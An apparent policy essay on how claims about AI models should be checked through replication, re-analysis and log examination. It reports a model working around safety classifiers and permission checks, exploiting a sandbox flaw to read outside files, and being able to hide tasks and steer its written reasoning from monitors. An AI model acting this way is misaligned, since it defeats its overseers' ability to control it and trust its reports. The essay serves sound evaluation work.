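How often a model refuses or complies depends on the requests in the test. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 gave harmless responses to single harmful requests slightly less often than Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. Suppose a model responds harmlessly to 90% of requests about drugs and 99% of all others. Its overall rate is 98.1% if a tenth of the test concerns drugs, and 96.3% if three tenths do. Both figures would reproduce, so a claim about harmful requests in general needs a replication with new requests. The replication is enough if its requests resemble those people actually send and the model has the same safeguards as in normal use.

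Safeguards can change the rate considerably. Anthropic writes in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the safety instructions on its chat site improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as a coding and computer-use agent without the additional safeguards it uses in production, and the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. This result is evidence about the model, but an attacker using the public service would also have to get past the safeguards.

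Rare behaviour takes many trials to measure. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found that the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of responses. An independent team would need about 30,000 responses without a single case to show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.01%. It should also use a different detection method, since the same monitor would miss the same cases.

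When two measured rates disagree, it is often because the requests or the safeguards differed. An assessment should then report both rates with their conditions, unless someone finds an error in one of them.

### Findings that a model is below a danger threshold

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic concluded that the model does not cross the CB-2 threshold for replacing the scarce specialists behind novel chemical or biological weapons. It based this mainly on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. The two models showed only modest differences across Anthropic's tests, and Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. The conclusion is therefore only as sound as the one about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had published three weeks earlier.

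According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 has few original ideas, poor strategic judgement and poor calibration, and makes mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch. The evidence comes largely from red teaming, in which people try to get dangerous help from the model. Experts rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Two chemistry experts considered its help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third rated it 0. Biology experts gave it a median rating of 2, and nobody gave it a 4.

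Rerunning the automated tests would add little because the conclusion does not depend on low scores. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 on them notable. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. These tests concern the lower CB-1 threshold. A second team that got the same scores would confirm that the model knows a lot of virology, which Anthropic does not dispute.

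An exact rerun is also bad at catching the most important error here, which is that the tests failed to bring out an ability the model has. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model crosses the threshold, and the developer's tests miss 30% of models that do but never flag one that does not. After a negative result, the chance that the model crosses the threshold is 0.06 / 0.86, or 7%. A rerun that misses the same models leaves it at 7%. If a second method also misses 30% of such models, but for unrelated reasons, a negative result from it lowers the chance to 0.018 / 0.818, or about 2%.

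Two features of the testing give reason to suspect a blind spot. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique based on public evidence, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross the threshold, but questions a test in which the model competes with human participants at designing RNA sequences. The model had a budget of one million tokens, which would cost about $50, while the participants had two to three hours of work that the reviewers value at $150 to $250 an hour. If a larger budget would raise the model's score, a rerun with the same limit would not reveal it. Red teamers also generally used an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, which occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks, though Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

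The reviewers also point out that fewer than ten experts may have taken part. If one in ten qualified experts would have rated the model's help at 4, there is a 73% chance that none of three experts would do so, and a 35% chance that none of ten would. Asking new experts would therefore provide more information than asking the same ones again. As a positive control, the new team should also have the experts rate advice from real world-leading specialists without knowing its source. If the experts seldom gave that advice a 4 either, the lack of 4s for the model would be only weak evidence that its help fell short of a specialist's.

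One result for Mythos 5.1 arguably points the other way. Frontier Design Group, an outside organisation, paired five PhD-level biologists with experts in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group and Anthropic conclude that generalists with the model largely overcame the gap in expertise in this scenario.

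This exercise comes close to testing whether a model can replace a specialist, so it is a good candidate for replication on other problems. It was also too small to answer that question. Five teams form only ten possible pairs, so even if the two specialist teams had taken the top two places, chance alone would produce that result one time in ten.

Comparisons between models have their own weaknesses. On an older version of the Virology Capabilities Test, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the updated version, they scored 0.55 and 0.59. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and a change in the harness was enough to reverse the order. Comparing each new model only with the last could also miss a series of modest gains that together cross the threshold. Anthropic found modest gains from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, and modest differences between Mythos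 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for catastrophic risks. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi explains that the old wording covered significant help to attackers in general, while the new wording covers only replacing scarce, world-leading experts. He considers the new threshold strictly harder to cross and objects that a lack of such experts is only one of many barriers to a weapon. Rerunning the tests cannot resolve that dispute. An assessment should therefore quote the definition in force, because "below CB-2" is not the same claim before and after the change.

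Anthropic had outsiders test Opus 5.5, and its announcement names Frontier Design and METR. METR (2026) had ten business days of access and studied whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. It did not aim to verify compliance with any threshold, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR's work therefore does not check the weapons finding, and describing Opus 5.5 as "independently evaluated" could easily mislead readers into thinking that it does.

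A finding that a model lacks an ability needs replication by an independent team that uses its own methods and experts and makes a serious effort to draw the ability out. No number of failed attempts can prove that the ability is absent, but several independent attempts, including a positive control, would be enough to support a statement with an early expiry date. A single genuine success would show that the finding is wrong. Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 5.5 is plausible, but until it is replicated this way, an assessment should present it as the company's judgement.

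### Effects on human users

A test of a model alone cannot establish how much the model helps people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured this directly. The trial assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on tasks that represent the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each participant was in.

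The core sequence consisted of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Four of the 77 people with language models completed it (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is about one person, and the 95% interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

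Hong and colleagues planned their trial for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By the usual approximation, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power would take about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as took part.

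Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). The group with models also got further in 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing the results, the team designed an analysis that combined all the tasks, and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. It is therefore accurate to report that the main result showed no significant difference, but not that the models had no effect.

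The gap between these results and the models' high scores on biology tests may have several causes. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and novices may not have recognised the mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Some participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. However, heavier users did not do significantly better at cell culture. A team that only repeated the biology tests could not have learned any of this.

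The trial needs a replication because it was small. Another team should test the same models with new participants, preferably more of them, to learn whether the finding about mid-2025 models holds. A strict reproduction is impossible because the original participants are no longer novices after eight weeks in a laboratory.

Assessing the risk today instead requires a re-measurement with newer models, whose results would neither confirm nor refute the 2025 result. The models changed even during the original trial, when participants gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before it ended.

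One trial could serve both purposes by comparing three groups: one with the internet alone, one with the mid-2025 models and one with current models. The second group would replicate the original test, and the difference between the second and third would measure the change. This is possible only while the mid-2025 models remain available. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. They supplied the laboratory and materials and used models without safety classifiers, so their trial does not measure what a novice could do alone with a public service.

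A claim about users needs replication with new participants, and several trials are sufficient if together they give a precise estimate. When trials disagree, they may have differed in participants, tasks or training, or one of the results may be due to chance.

### Trends across models

A trend claim needs re-analysis with different starting dates and with individual models left out, plus bridging runs if the test has changed. It is well supported if a similar trend appears on tasks another team has built and validated independently. One set of tasks is not enough, because doubling times differ between software and hacking tasks.

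The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Claude Opus 5 scores 162.1 and Claude Fable 5 scores 161 on an index Anthropic uses to compare overall capability. Opus 5 is the first Opus model to fall on the trend of Anthropic's more powerful Mythos models rather than on the lower long-term trend. But a single model can land on either trend by chance if its margin of error is wider than the gap between them. An analyst would need results for several more Opus models to conclude that they now follow the faster Mythos trend.

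When a trend claim extends to future models, each new model tests it. If later models fall below the predicted line, the trend may have slowed, or the original estimate may have depended too much on a few models. Either way, the measurements of the older models can still be correct.

### Systems now in use

A commercial service may behave differently from the model snapshot that evaluators tested. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on all of the hacking tests in its system card, but Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) explains that the service reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Customers of the same model may also have different options, because a new safeguard that stops users from editing earlier parts of a conversation applies only to developer accounts created since 31 August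 2026.

Safeguards can also change after release. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's blocked biology requests by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. A refusal rate measured in July would no longer describe the service in September.

A claim about a system in use requires a recent measurement through the interface that users have. This is enough if the evaluators record the account type and the date of the test, and keep checking for changes. If the new result differs from the old one, the service may have changed, or the original test may have used a different configuration.

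### Past incidents

Before the release of Mythos 5.1, an outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) to read files outside it. Anthropic rates the incident as low severity. Rerunning the test could show whether the model would do this again, but not what it did that time. If a model does something once in 10,000 runs, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 reruns would not show it.

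The necessary check is an independent examination of the logs to establish which files the model opened in this incident, what instructions it had and whether anyone had changed the records. The model's written reasoning is not enough. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing hidden tasks undetected, which the company takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The examiner should compare the transcript with records that the model could not alter, such as the host computer's log of file access.

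If the two sets of records are complete and agree, they are enough to establish what happened. If they contradict the published account, the account needs correcting. If records are missing, the claim remains unresolved, and a rerun cannot replace them. The severity rating is a judgement, so other experts should be able to examine the same logs and reach their own.

The National Academies note that direct replication may be impossible for events such as earthquakes and epidemics, and that researchers rely instead on data from past events, well-maintained datasets and a careful account of the uncertainties. AI incidents pose a similar problem, so companies have to preserve the logs before anyone knows which ones will matter.

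### Three objections to requiring replication

A strict replication requirement would exclude most evidence about the newest models. Anthropic ran most of its tests of Mythos 5.1 itself, and outside teams often get only a few days of access. Waiting for a replication could also delay a warning. If one team has a verified record of a model carrying out a dangerous attack, governments should hear about it before a second team repeats the work.

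This is a good argument against excluding unreplicated evidence, but not against limiting what an assessment concludes from it. The experts can still report that Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 to be below its threshold. They need the replication only to state, as their own conclusion, that the model cannot replace a specialist. Reported scores and verified demonstrations do not need a replication.

According to the National Academies, the goal of science is to understand the overall effect shown by a set of studies, rather than to determine whether one study has replicated another. They advise against basing a serious decision on a single study, however promising, and against treating a single contrary study as refuting conclusions that several lines of evidence support.

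Suppose a second trial of the same models found that 9 of 77 people completed the core sequence with language models and 4 of 76 without. Together, the two trials would have 13 successes among 154 people with the models and 9 among 152 without, a ratio of success rates of about 1.4 with a 95% interval from roughly 0.6 to 3.2. The trials would be compatible, and the effect would still be uncertain. Someone who compared only the verdicts might instead conclude that the first trial had failed to replicate, because it found slightly less success with the models and the second found more than twice as much.

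The warning is therefore a reason to combine replications instead of counting passes and failures. It applies less well to claims that a model cannot do something, because a single verified success refutes them. Combining studies is harder for AI than for many other subjects. Trials of aspirin can accumulate for decades because the drug stays the same, but a model may have only one or two good studies before its developer replaces it. Averaging in results from its successor would hide the differences between the two models.

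Some tests are too dangerous or time-consuming to repeat. Nobody should build a weapon to check whether a model can help someone build one. The trial by Hong and colleagues took about 22,600 hours of participants' time in the laboratory, not counting staff time. But replication does not require the same procedure, so researchers can often use a safer task that demands similar skills, as Frontier Design Group did with its crop disease. They must then also assume that success on the safer task predicts success on the dangerous one.

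When even a substitute is impractical, an outside team can examine the original evidence in confidence. *Review of the CB risk determination* suggests giving an assessor access to all the non-public data behind a finding, answering follow-up questions, and letting the assessor publish its conclusions. This kind of re-analysis can reveal a weak argument or a misreported result, but not an ability that the original tests failed to bring out.

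The National Academies also give criteria for deciding which replications are worth paying for. These include importance for policy, a surprising or controversial result, possible bias from the funding source and weaknesses in the original study. The Opus 5.5 threshold finding meets several of these criteria, because it affects public safety, comes from the company that sells the model and depends partly on a few experts' ratings. A change of 0.1 points in an MMMU-Pro score meets almost none of them.

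### Labels for the checks a claim has passed

An assessment could instead include every claim and label it with the checks it has passed. This would keep early evidence in the assessment and let readers judge it. The National Academies similarly recommend that the strength of claims in journal articles and conference submissions reflect the standards of reproducibility and replicability to which the work is held.

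Labels alone have several weaknesses. Readers may treat them as grades, so a trivial score labeled "reproduced" could look more reliable than an important demonstration without a label. A list of passed checks would also omit checks that failed or that nobody attempted. Labels can also go out of date, as some of ACM's badges may have.

Labels would work better combined with limits on wording. Each label should name the snapshot, the type of check, who did it, the date and the result, including failures. The label for the Opus 5.5 finding might read: "Developer's judgement, September 2026, under the developer's revised threshold. Replication by an independent team: none cited in the developer's summary. Review again when the model or its safeguards change, and within six months." The experts could then include the finding at once, but could not shorten it to "Opus 5.5 cannot help develop novel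 weapons", which is much broader than what Anthropic concluded.

Checking a claim takes more work than citing a system card, and small teams may not manage it for hundreds of references. They could start with the claims in the executive summary, which policymakers are most likely to read. The table lists the check each kind of claim needs before the experts state it as their own conclusion.

| Claim | Necessary check | Sufficient check | What a failed check shows |
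|---|---|---|---|
| Reported score | Recomputation from saved outputs | Reproduction by a second team within a tolerance | An error in the score, the description or the choice of snapshot |
| Demonstrated capability | Examination of the recorded success | The same, plus repeated runs if the claim is about reliability | A flawed record removes the demonstration, while a failed repeat only lowers the estimated reliability |
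| Rate of behaviour or refusal | Replication with new requests | Replication with realistic requests and the safeguards in normal use | The rate depends on the requests or safeguards, or one measurement is wrong |
| Danger threshold not reached | Independent replication with different methods and strong effort | Several such attempts with a positive control, for a limited time | One genuine success refutes the finding |
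| Effect on human users | Replication with new participants | Several trials that together give a precise estimate, with current models if the claim is about today | The effect varies with people, tasks or training, or a result was due to chance |
| Trend across models | Re-analysis, and bridging runs if the test has changed | A similar trend on independently built tasks | The trend depends on the tasks, period or models, or has changed |
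| System now in use | Re-measurement through the users' interface | A recent measurement with continued checks for changes | The service has changed, or the earlier test used another configuration |
| Past incident | Independent examination of the logs | Complete records from separate sources that agree | Contradictory records mean the account is wrong, and missing ones leave it unresolved |
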